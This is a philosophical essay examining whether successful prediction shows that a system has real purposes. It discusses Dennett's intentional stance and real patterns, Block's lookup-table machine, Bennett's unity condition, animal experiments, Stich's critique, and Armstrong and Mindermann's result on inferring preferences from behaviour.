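Dennett argues that the intentional stance is useful when the other stances are too laborious and there is reason to think that a thing is well designed. The good design, rather than the convenience, explains why the predictions come true. He imagines travellers to a distant planet who find unfamiliar things that move about, multiply and decay. If natural selection has shaped these creatures, they will respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can work out what is dangerous or useful to the creatures,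 ascribe suitable beliefs and desires, and predict what they will do. They don't have to assume that the creatures share any human feelings. With the chess computer, the programmers' work gives reason to expect good performance.

Selection provides less of a guarantee than Dennett suggests, because it favours what worked in past surroundings. A moth circles a lamp even though its ancestors survived and reproduced for many generations. Dennett allows for some failures of this kind. When a newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, we say that it "believes" this is its mother, but we keep the word in quotation marks. He thinks we hedge more when the behaviour is less adaptable.

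### Does the design stance assume a designer?

Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* that the design stance is ambiguous. They distinguish the teleological design stance, which assumes only that a thing has a purpose and parts with functions, from the intentional designer stance, which also assumes that an agent designed it that way.

Dennett writes in both ways. He says that the designer's intentions don't matter when someone buys an old iron to use as a doorstop. But when he discusses knowing how a chess computer is designed, he seems to mean how its programmers intended it to work, and he often writes about "Mother Nature" designing organisms.

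Vermaas and colleagues argue that people need both stances. After an explosion in a gas tank, engineers may find that a sparking switch functioned as a detonator, without supposing that anyone designed it for that. But archaeologists sometimes have to consider the makers. Some Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and could have worked as batteries. On a rival account, they held sacred scrolls, and their makers believed the metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror. Archaeologists could not reach this second account just by asking what the vessels would be good at.

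The intentional designer stance applies the intentional stance to a second being, so it makes stronger assumptions than the intentional stance alone, which people usually treat as making the strongest. The intentional designer stance is also the only version of the design stance that includes step 3, the claim that something existed beforehand and had the outcome as its aim. Harvey needed only the teleological version to predict where the veins would swell.

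The distinction may also settle a dispute about which stance is more basic. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that the intentional stance depends on the design stance. If an organism had acquired rational habits by accident, she says, we would be foolish to expect them to continue. Matthew Ratcliffe argues instead that we can see nature as designed only if we first take the intentional stance. Vermaas and colleagues suggest that Millikan is right about the teleological design stance and Ratcliffe about the intentional designer stance.

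### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett argues in *True Believers* that taking the intentional stance towards a lectern gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. He uses the example to address the problem that, if anyone may take the stance towards anything, even furniture could count as an intentional system. He imagines that the lectern in the room where he is speaking believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But we already knew that the lectern would stay put, and made up the belief and desire to fit.

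That reply raises a harder problem. A sufficiently clever physicist wouldn't need the intentional stance to predict people either, so people might count as believers only for observers who can't do the physics. Nozick suggested imagining Martians who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They follow every particle on Wall Street and can predict closing share prices days ahead.

Dennett thinks these Martians would still miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But they don't see that the market would have responded in the same way if he had placed the order with quite different movements, or if another broker had placed it.

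He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop on the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

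Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. By competing with the human, the Martian already treats him as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett concludes that intelligent beings cannot avoid taking the stance towards themselves and one another. Another difficulty is that the Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved differently. They would then know that many different movements have the same result, but they would have no way of grouping those movements together. Dennett therefore needs to explain why one grouping is more real than another.

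By 1981 his position had changed. He says people are still free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed if they did is an objective fact. He also now claims that if the stance reliably predicts a great deal of something's behaviour, that thing really is a believer.

### Descriptions shorter than the data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say what makes a pattern real. He begins with six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program produced them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars, and adding random noise. Frames A and C have 25 per cent noise, D has almost none, and F has so much that nobody could tell it from random dots.

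Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Sending D as the rule for the bars plus a list of exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett adopts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. A pattern is therefore real if some description of the data is shorter than the raw data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

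How much noise a pattern can survive depends on how efficiently we describe the exceptions. Suppose that the noise level $p$ is the proportion of dots with the wrong colour. It takes 10 bits to give the position of one dot among 900. The best possible code for random errors takes about

$$900\,[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)]$$

bits on average. The table leaves out the few extra bits for the rule itself.

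| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the best code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

At 25 per cent noise, listing the exceptions takes far more space than sending every dot. The pattern is still real by Dennett's test, because a better code takes about 170 fewer bits than sending every dot. At 50 per cent noise, no code saves any space.

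This also explains what is wrong with attributing beliefs to the lectern. "It stays where it is" already describes everything the lectern does, so adding a belief about the centre of civilization only makes the description longer.

### Gliders and chess players on a grid

Dennett's second example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each with eight neighbours and each either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other cell turns off or stays off.

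If three cells in a row are on, the middle one has two neighbours on and stays on. The two end cells have one each and go off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three and come on, so the row becomes a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again. A group of five cells called a glider regains its shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. No cell moves, but someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict that this one will be 100 cells further along after 400 ticks, if nothing gets in its way.

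In principle, someone could build a computer out of such shapes. By one estimate, a version that could also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. If the computer were playing chess, someone could predict what it will do by applying the rule to every cell, by following its program, or by working out White's best move. These methods correspond to the three stances, applied to a world in which nothing is hidden. Working out the best move is by far the easiest method, but it is risky because the program may play badly or a stray glider may damage the machine.

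Dennett calls the saving here "compression", but it differs from the saving with the bars. The first grid and the rule already give a short and complete description of everything that follows, so thinking about chess moves mainly saves calculation. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, emphasizes this kind of usefulness. A pattern is real, according to what he calls "Dennett's Criterion", if theories that include it explain and predict well. A fluid, for example, meets this criterion. Describing each of some 10²⁴ atoms in a small box takes six numbers per atom, but physicists can predict the fluid's behaviour from how its density, pressure and temperature vary across the box.

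### What happens inside the head

A successful prediction from the intentional stance reveals little about what produced the behaviour. In 1971 Dennett predicted that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would have predicted the same of Martians who could talk to us, so he would learn nothing about how human brains do arithmetic from being right.

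*True Believers* separates two claims. The first, which Dennett considers established, is that people's behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. The second is that a matching pattern in the brain produces that behaviour, perhaps as sentences in a "language of thought". He thinks some version of the second claim will probably turn out to be true, but that nobody should treat it as obvious.

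The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs could be real only if the second claim was true. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett answers by describing another way to make the bars. The process starts with black dots scattered so that they cluster around five positions across a frame. It then repeatedly picks three dots at random, one above another, and gives them all the colour most of them have. This produces fairly sharp bars, although nothing in the process specifies ten black dots followed by ten white ones. The order in people's behaviour might similarly come from many small processes, none of which resembles a belief.

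What is inside the system still matters. The few "beliefs" we might ascribe to a thermostat would fit just as well if somebody connected it to a water tank instead of a heater. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that recognizes shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. As its behaviour becomes more versatile, its internal organization has to become more complicated, and fewer other jobs would suit it.

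Dennett also thinks that beliefs have effects. A restaurant sign that says "Free Lunch" should attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York can read it. Changing the colour of the letters would matter less. To predict the size of the crowd, we need to know what the sign leads people to believe.

### What depends on the observer

Dennett argued in 1991 that a shorter description can exist whether or not anyone notices it, but that which pattern someone notices or uses depends on the person. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate more. Both can make money, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them has found the real pattern.

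Dennett accepts that two ways of interpreting a woman called Ella might predict her behaviour equally well overall but disagree about whether she will kill herself. Even if she does, he says, the interpreter who predicted otherwise may be entitled to count this as noise, and there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gave her real beliefs.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, asks how people come to find such patterns in the first place. He draws on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the world to reduce the errors. In his view, this is a way of extracting real patterns from sensory data. A good model $M$ of data $D$ keeps the total description short:

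$$\text{total length} = L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the length of what we must add to recover the data. His example is the string 0110111001101110. If we count one bit for each digit in the repeated unit and one for each error, repeating "01" eight times takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying the string takes 16. He picks "01101111" as the best of the three. But repeating "01101110" twice reproduces the string exactly and takes only 8 bits, so the best model on a list may not be the best possible model.

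Gładziejewski agrees with Dennett that compressibility is objective but the choice between compressions depends partly on the needs and limits of whoever uses them. Unlike Dennett, he looks for the patterns in the observer's sensory data. A brain in a vat that received the same signals as an ordinary person would therefore find the same patterns, and he thinks a door in its simulated world would be as real as an ordinary door.

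If we treat purposes in the same way, a puppet and an animal that look exactly alike to an audience show the same pattern, even though the puppet's movements come from the puppeteer's purposes. We could cut the puppet's strings to test whether the pattern belongs to its own behaviour.

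## Does successful prediction show that the purpose is really there?

Dennett once imagined discovering that some "people" are organic puppets that Martians steer by remote control, and he listed this among the discoveries that would upset what we say about believers. But the intentional stance would predict these puppets as well as it predicts anyone, and by 1981 Dennett held that anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts in great detail really is a believer. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay that first appeared in 1981, quotes the puppet remark against him. If the puppets aren't believers, then predictive success doesn't make something a believer.

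Someone who predicts the puppets' behaviour by ascribing purposes to them has detected real purposes, and her only mistake is attributing them to the puppets rather than to the Martians.

### A machine that looks up its answers

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, makes the same point with a machine instead of Martians. The machine takes the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with it and with a person and tries to tell which is which. Suppose the test lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast, so only a finite number of conversations would fit into the hour. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

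When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It has a sensible answer to anything the judge might type, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

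Block's example is about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, but it works for purposes too. Suppose the machine changes the subject whenever the judge mentions money. The judge may decide that the machine wants to avoid the topic, and this will help her predict what it types next. But only the programmers wanted to avoid the topic, or imagined someone who did, and they finished their work before the conversation began.

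One objection is that this just gives "intelligent" a new meaning. Block replies with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by playing each one's moves against the other. Anyone who had thought him a genius would change her mind on learning this, without thinking that she had changed what "genius" means. Block accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence. He thinks the list machine merely repeats its programmers' intelligence, because somebody had already thought of every joke it makes.

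The obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block takes an estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour. That gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations. He also describes a version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half the sentences, this version still needs about $10^{750}$ branches, and the observable universe contains only around $10^{80}$ atoms.

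Block answers that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also speculates that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, which would leave room for the list. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) reports Shieber's calculation of how much information a region of space and time can hold and transmit. On that calculation, a machine relying on memorized answers could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. Shieber (2006) had already argued that the test can show that a machine meets the extra conditions critics like Block demand, if we accept statistical proof in place of logical proof.

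Shieber seems right about the evidence. Someone who has talked sensibly with a machine for an hour can be sure that it isn't reading from a complete list. But knowing this helps her only because it rules out one account of what is inside the machine, so it doesn't refute Block's claim about what intelligence is. Block replies similarly to people who would define intelligence as giving sensible answers without an exponentially growing search. He says they have added a condition about how the machine produces its answers, and so have conceded his point.

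Block's other examples are less convincing. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and therefore does whatever you would do. He thinks it would only be calculating paths, even when it produced a philosophical argument. Unlike the list, this computer has to follow everything that happens in your brain while you think, so it is much less obvious that nothing in it is thinking.

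### A thirsty lawn

The philosopher John Searle distinguishes three things people might mean by saying that something is about, or directed at, something else. A thirsty man's desire for water is "intrinsic" and does not depend on what anyone says about him. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its meaning is "derived". If someone says that her lawn is thirsty, she speaks only "as if" it wanted water. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle thinks that the meaning of language depends on the more basic, biological directedness of minds and brains. Murphy (2014) quotes a passage in which Searle puts his carburettor in the same class as his thermostat.

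If we describe a lawn as if it were thirsty, we can correctly predict that it will turn brown and that watering it will make it green again. Hardly anyone concludes from this that grass has desires.

Searle's best-known argument extends the point to conversation. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers he passes out make sense to people who read Chinese, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics often reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

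Bennett thinks the example seems to show that there are limits on what can go on inside a thinker, but that we learn almost nothing from it about what those limits are. This is the main weakness in Searle's position. He can say that a brain has real purposes and a carburettor doesn't, but he gives an observer no way to classify an unfamiliar case.

Some philosophers also deny that intrinsic directedness is special to minds. Course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi describe Fred Dretske's example of a compass, which indicates north because the Earth's magnetic field causes its needle to point there, whether or not anyone reads it. This kind of directedness is very limited, because if someone puts a magnet beside the compass, the needle responds to the magnet, and only a person who wanted to find north has any reason to call this a mistake.

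Dennett argues instead that human purposes are derived too, since natural selection designed us much as engineers design a chess computer. Searle can answer that a sentence gets its meaning from people who mean something by it, whereas natural selection doesn't mean anything. So Dennett's comparison doesn't remove the difference between a person and a sentence, though it is fair to ask why being born rather than built should matter.

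### Bennett's unity condition

The lawn is an easy case because a simpler account of it is available. Bennett's unity condition turns this idea into a test. It allows us to attribute thoughts and wants only where doing so unites behaviour that no single mechanistic generalization covers.

He asks why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by what it wants when chemistry offers deeper and more widely applicable explanations. One answer, which he finds incredible, is that some movements have no chemical explanation. Another is that we often don't know the chemistry, but he thinks this would be a disappointing defence of explaining behaviour by belief and desire if it were the best we had. His own answer is that, where the condition holds, talking about wants adds something we would miss if we considered only the chemistry. It lets us make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit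 somehow" without knowing which muscles the animal will use.

A mechanistic generalization, in Bennett's sense, links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, though it can have a few adjustable settings. On his account, the thermostat's behaviour doesn't qualify for an explanation by purpose because the thermostat has only one such link.

Bennett also considers a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. We would naturally say that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks this is how to get it. Suppose we then discover that the fly's nearness always triggers the tongue and the fly's position always sets the tongue's direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" He takes the naturalness of this response as evidence for his condition.

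A hunting mammal passes the test because it responds to many kinds of evidence of food. But an animal that seems to do this may be responding to a single smell that we can't detect, so the test depends on how the animal perceives the inputs.

Donald Davidson objected that, under this condition, a creature could lose its thoughts because someone made a discovery. A chameleon would want flies until a physiologist found the mechanism, and then it would no longer want them. Bennett replies that the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether we know about it, so the physiologist would have discovered that the chameleon never wanted flies.

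Bennett replies to Peacocke that a fixed response to one kind of stimulus is little sign of thought. A different case is a creature that has only one way of catching flies but might make that movement after seeing a fly, hearing a buzz or feeling a twig tremble. This creature does seem to be pursuing flies, and it meets the condition because varied inputs are enough to satisfy it. If instead one unvarying stimulus set off many different movements, each suited to the situation, that would be magic, since nothing would guide the creature to the suitable one.

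Bennett later decided that this was not enough. Suppose Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and these happen to be all the cities he knows with a ward system of government. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true of every city he knows, but it doesn't explain why he hates any of them and gives no reason to expect him to hate the next such city. An animal might likewise contain dozens of mechanisms that happened to bring it food, in which case saying that it seeks food would only summarize them.

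So there must be some reason why the mechanisms occur together. Evolution could explain it. If an animal's ancestors kept these mechanisms because they brought in food, we can expect the animal to have others that do the same. A designer who wanted a food-seeker could also explain it, as could an ability to learn, because an animal that can learn tends to pick up new ways of getting food and abandon ways that have stopped working.

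Surprisingly, Block's list machine seems to meet the condition. Bennett counts mechanisms by the links between inputs and outputs, and treats links as belonging to one mechanism only if they differ in just a few settings. By that count the list contains an enormous number of mechanisms, and a designer put them all there so that the machine would converse sensibly. Bennett can accept this because he offers the condition only as necessary. He suggests that a thinker may also need internal routes that tend to share parts when they serve the same goal, and the entries on Block's list are not connected in this way.

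### Spiders on a tower and rats at a lever

Applying Bennett's condition requires some knowledge of what produces the behaviour, and experimenters have found ways to get it, as with the *Portia* spiders that Okasha discusses. In 1997 the biologists Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson let each spider look at prey from a raised starting point. Only one of the two routes from there led to the prey. To take that route, the spider had to climb down and lose sight of the prey, and sometimes walk past the entrance to the wrong route. The spiders chose the right route more often than the wrong one.

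Two years later, Tarsitano and Richard Andrew recorded where the spiders looked before setting out. A spider's gaze tended to follow horizontal features and turn back at a gap. As a result, the spider looked more and more at the route without a gap, which was also the one it usually took. A spider that does this could pick a good route without picturing the journey.

The spider may still keep something in mind, though. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Jackson tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, which viewed two boxes, one containing prey, from the top of a tower. The spiders could no longer see the prey once they left the tower, yet all 15 species chose the walkway leading to it significantly more often than the other. Something they saw from the top must have affected which walkway they chose. Whether this counts as a plan depends partly on how much we require of a plan.

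Even if the spider chooses its routes by a rule, it may still be after prey. *Portia* also plucks the webs of other spiders to lure them, trying different signals until one works. Bennett's condition could therefore rule out "it plans its route" and still allow "it wants to catch that spider".

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson designed a more direct test of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. Two accounts predict that a hungry rat will press a lever that delivers food. The rat might want the food and have learned that pressing brings it, or the food might simply have strengthened a habit of pressing whenever the lever is there.

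In their 1981 experiment, Adams and Dickinson gave rats one type of food pellet for pressing a lever and another type whatever the rats did. After some rats had eaten the earned type, they were given an injection that caused nausea, so they came to dislike those pellets. Other rats had the same treatment with the free type. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but now it produced nothing.

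One group of rats had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn, and they pressed the lever less than the other group. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The final test had to be run without pellets, because an unpleasant pellet after each press could have weakened a mere habit. The rats had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had later learned about the food.

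Adams found in 1982 that whether rats keep pressing for pellets they no longer want to eat depends on how much training they have had. After he made the pellets unpleasant to them, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less, while rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as before.

Before the pellets made any of the rats ill, an observer could have predicted the behaviour of both sets by saying that they pressed because they wanted food. Only changing the food's value to the rats showed that this explained the pressing of one set much better than that of the other. The test compares groups, so it doesn't show whether the explanation holds for each rat. It also leaves open whether the rats consciously want anything and how they represent the pellets, since a chain of associations from lever to pellet to nausea might be enough to produce the result.

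A defender of Dennett can fairly point out that this is one more behavioural prediction, since it doesn't examine the rat's internal workings. The experiment does show that successful predictions are much stronger evidence of a purpose when they cover situations in which a habit and a purpose would lead to different behaviour.

### People who predictably go wrong

The rats that had made 500 presses behaved predictably, but nobody could have predicted this behaviour by asking what a rational agent that disliked the pellets would do. Stich argues that people are often like this, and that assuming they are rational therefore misdescribes them.

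One of his sources is the psychologist Peter Wason's work on reasoning. In Wason's best-known task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. Someone who knows this will predict people's choices better than someone who works out the right answer and expects them to give it.

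Dennett said that we question what someone noticed or wanted before we question her rationality. Stich thinks this is plainly false of familiar mistakes. If a boy at a lemonade stand hands over the wrong change, we suppose that he is bad at sums, not that he has odd beliefs about the value of coins, and we still think he has beliefs.

The ideal also distorts our judgements of blame. Stich describes a safety engineer, Oscar, who fails to prevent an explosion. The data on his desk logically implied danger, but only through a theorem that a mathematician proved six months after the accident. A perfectly rational agent would have known about the danger, because it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Oscar has an excuse because he didn't know.

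Desires raise a similar problem. A man who dislikes heat spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. He doesn't find spiders pretty and can't sell them. No theory of rationality implies that he ought to want this spider, yet he clearly went to Nevada because he wanted it.

Stich argues that Dennett cannot appeal to evolution to show that we must be nearly rational, because natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything that looks similar will have many false beliefs about food, but they will do it little harm if there is plenty else to eat.

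A better defence is to start with the ideal and allow for known departures from it. In 1971 Dennett was wary of this, comparing it to adding a chess rule that permits a certain number of illegal moves. By 1981 he accepted that we rely on a lot of experience of how people actually behave, but said that this experience rests on a framework of rationality. This is partly right, because to predict that someone will turn over the 4, we have to assume that she understands the instructions and wants to get the answer right.

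Stich thinks we can keep the framework without the ideal. On his view, to say that someone believes it is raining is to say that she is in an inner state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It is raining". The lemonade seller is easy to understand because we compare other people with ourselves, and we know that we make mistakes in arithmetic. The same comparison explains why we would be baffled by a guard who had memorized an order to evacuate when a red light flashed, saw it flash, and said that evacuating had never occurred to him.

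This seems a better account of what people do when they ascribe beliefs, and it counts against Dennett's definition more than against the ascriptions themselves, since the collector still wants the spider. But the account makes it hard to describe minds very unlike ours. Stich himself asks whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right, or merely some food, and doubts that the question has a clear meaning.

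### Are some patterns more real than others?

Dennett's 1991 account requires only that a real pattern allow a description shorter than the raw data. Millhouse (2022), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this account and undermines the usual case for real patterns. Dennett treats a high-level model as a compressed version of the fine detail underneath it. One reason to doubt this is that "She is walking to the bakery" is much shorter than a record of every movement she makes, but nobody could reconstruct the record from it. Adding the corrections needed to do so would remove most of the saving in length.

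McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, goes further and argues that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He starts from the fact that we can write any set of data as the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder, which we call noise.

| Pattern | Its values | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternate 3 and 5 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Count upwards | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 0, 1, −1, −1 |

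The alternating pattern looks better, since its remainder is nearly all zeros. If the next two numbers are 3 and 5, it also predicts them correctly, while counting upwards misses by 4 and 3. McAllister replies that this shows only how much noise comes with each pattern. To call one of them unreal, we would have to choose how much noise to allow, and nothing in the world determines that amount.

He also argues that how well a pattern compresses the data depends on what else is happening. Suppose a woman crosses an empty square to a bakery. Her goal gives a short description of her path. On market day the crowd pushes her about so much that "she drifts with the crowd" gives a shorter description than her goal does, though she wants to reach the bakery just as much. This is a good reason not to identify the real purpose with the best compression.

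McAllister's positive argument is that the world causes all the data, so something in the world must cause every part of it, including parts that look like noise. He points out that astronomers used to ignore the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records of starlight. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those records to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

But the ozone was a separate cause, since its level could have changed while the stars stayed the same. Nothing suggests that the counting pattern 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 has a separate cause that somebody could remove from the process, leaving 2, 3, 0, 1, −1, −1. Every number in the data has a cause, but it doesn't follow that every way of splitting the numbers corresponds to a way of splitting the causes. McAllister could answer that an experiment to find out would only produce more data, with as many patterns in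 it as before. If so, every purpose anyone ascribes to anything matches a real pattern, including the lectern's wish to stay at the centre of civilization, so the fact that the pattern is real would be no evidence for the purpose.

Even if McAllister is wrong, a short description that predicts well is good evidence only of some order in the data, and that order may not come from a purpose. The rule about Joe and the ward systems compresses forty facts into one, but it holds only by coincidence. The equation for the marble in the bowl compresses the marble's path and predicts where it will go next, but the marble has no purpose.

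### Causes, interpretations, fictions or nothing

Stich shares with Fodor the view that purposes are inner causes. A desire is a state of the system that helps produce its behaviour, and predictive success is evidence of such a state, though not proof. Dennett says this kind of realism treats the question of what someone believes like the question of whether she has a particular virus. The view can explain why Block's machine and the Martian puppets lack purposes, since neither has the right states inside. It also implies, as Stich accepts, that if brains turn out not to contain anything organized like beliefs and desires, then nobody has beliefs or desires.

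The rival view, which Dennett calls interpretationism, treats whether someone has a belief more like whether they have style or talent. On this view, once we have the best interpretation of everything a person does and would do, there is nothing further to find inside them. Davidson held a version of it, and Dennett places himself between the two views. Interpretationism means that a surprising discovery in neuroscience wouldn't show that people lack beliefs, but its defenders have to explain why the puppets don't count as having them. They could reply that the best interpretation covers what a thing would do if the Martians switched off their transmitter, but that reply already gives some weight to what causes the behaviour.

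The philosopher Adam Toon defends a third position, fictionalism, in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). Toon thinks that when we talk about minds, we pretend that people have something in their heads like the notes, maps and lists they make. Saying that a man believes the shop is shut is like saying that he has a note in his head that reads "The shop is shut". There is no note, but the pretence describes well how he is disposed to act, just as calling someone a bulldozer can convey something true about her. On this view, a prediction can succeed without the inner belief or desire existing, because the person's behaviour and abilities make the metaphor apt.

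Paul Churchland thinks we should aim to do without such talk altogether. In 1981 he argued that our everyday psychology is a theory, and a bad one. It explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness, and he thought it had hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. He expected neuroscience to replace beliefs and desires, as chemistry replaced phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Some philosophers object that he must believe his own claim in order to assert it. He replied that this assumes what is in dispute, like defending vital spirits by arguing that anyone who denied them would have to be dead.

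Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, reads the disagreement between Churchland and Dennett as one about compression. Explaining behaviour by wants leaves out most of what happens in a brain, and Champagne takes Churchland to be aiming at an explanation that leaves out nothing. He replies that no science works this way. Astronomers, for example, use Newton's laws so they don't have to list every position of every planet. This answers the objection that leaving out detail is a fault in itself, but not Churchland's complaint that explanations based on wants leave out the wrong things. Whether that complaint is right depends on how well psychology does without such explanations.

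The devaluation experiments are awkward for him. Adams and Dickinson predicted a difference that was new to them by asking whether rats press a lever because they want what it produces, and neuroscientists have since used the same test to look for the parts of the brain involved. The experiments are less awkward for Toon, who can say that the rats differ in how they are disposed to act and that only the inner picture of a pellet is pretence. But the rats that had made 100 presses and those that had made 500 had both learned to dislike the pellets, and both faced the same lever, so something inside them must account for the difference in what they did. A realist will ask why that isn't what we meant by a purpose all along.

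## Can behaviour settle which purpose a system has?

Every afternoon a host offers a guest tea or coffee, and the guest takes tea. Three explanations fit all her choices. The obvious one is that she prefers tea. She might instead prefer coffee but perversely always take the drink she likes less, or she might have no preference and take tea out of habit.

Few people would take the perverse guest seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that nothing in her behaviour rules this explanation out. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program is used to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. This is similar to the inverse planning that Baker and colleagues used to model human judgements.

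### Wants and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy $\pi$ gives the action she takes in each situation. Her reward function $R$ gives the value of each action in each situation, from −1 to 1. Her planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if

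$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Behaviour reveals only $\pi$, and for the guest at least three pairs produce it.

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | What the planner does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She prefers tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the highest value |
| She prefers coffee but is perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lowest value |
| She has a habit and no preference | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the values are |

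Armstrong and Mindermann show three ways to pair a planner with a reward function so that together they produce any given policy. In the first pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The second pair reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the first. The third uses a planner that produces the same policy from any reward function, so every reward function is compatible with every policy.

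They call the proof of this last point trivial. The point is important because it holds even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more evidence doesn't help.

Other ambiguities are easier to resolve. If the host always puts the tea on the left, the guest may want the cup on the left rather than the tea, and the host can find out by swapping the cups. But this works only if we assume that the guest takes what she wants.

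Bayes' rule needs the same assumption. To work out how probable the behaviour is if the person has reward function $R$, we have to average over the planners she might have:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

Suppose the host thinks that 99 per cent of people always take the drink they prefer and 1 per cent always take the other, and that these percentages are the same for tea-lovers and coffee-lovers. If the host starts out thinking the two preferences equally likely, seeing a guest take one cup of tea makes a preference for tea 99 times as likely as a preference for coffee. Another thousand cups of tea would not change those odds, because a coffee-lover who always takes the other drink would have drunk them too. The odds therefore come entirely from what the host assumed about people.

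### Why simplicity does not help

When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it with one short instruction, "apply $p$ to $R$". So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
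2. Each of the three odd pairs consists of the policy and a few short instructions. So they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. Reversing the signs in any pair also takes only a short instruction. So whatever the correct account of someone is, there is an equally good fit of about the same simplicity on which she wants the exact opposite.

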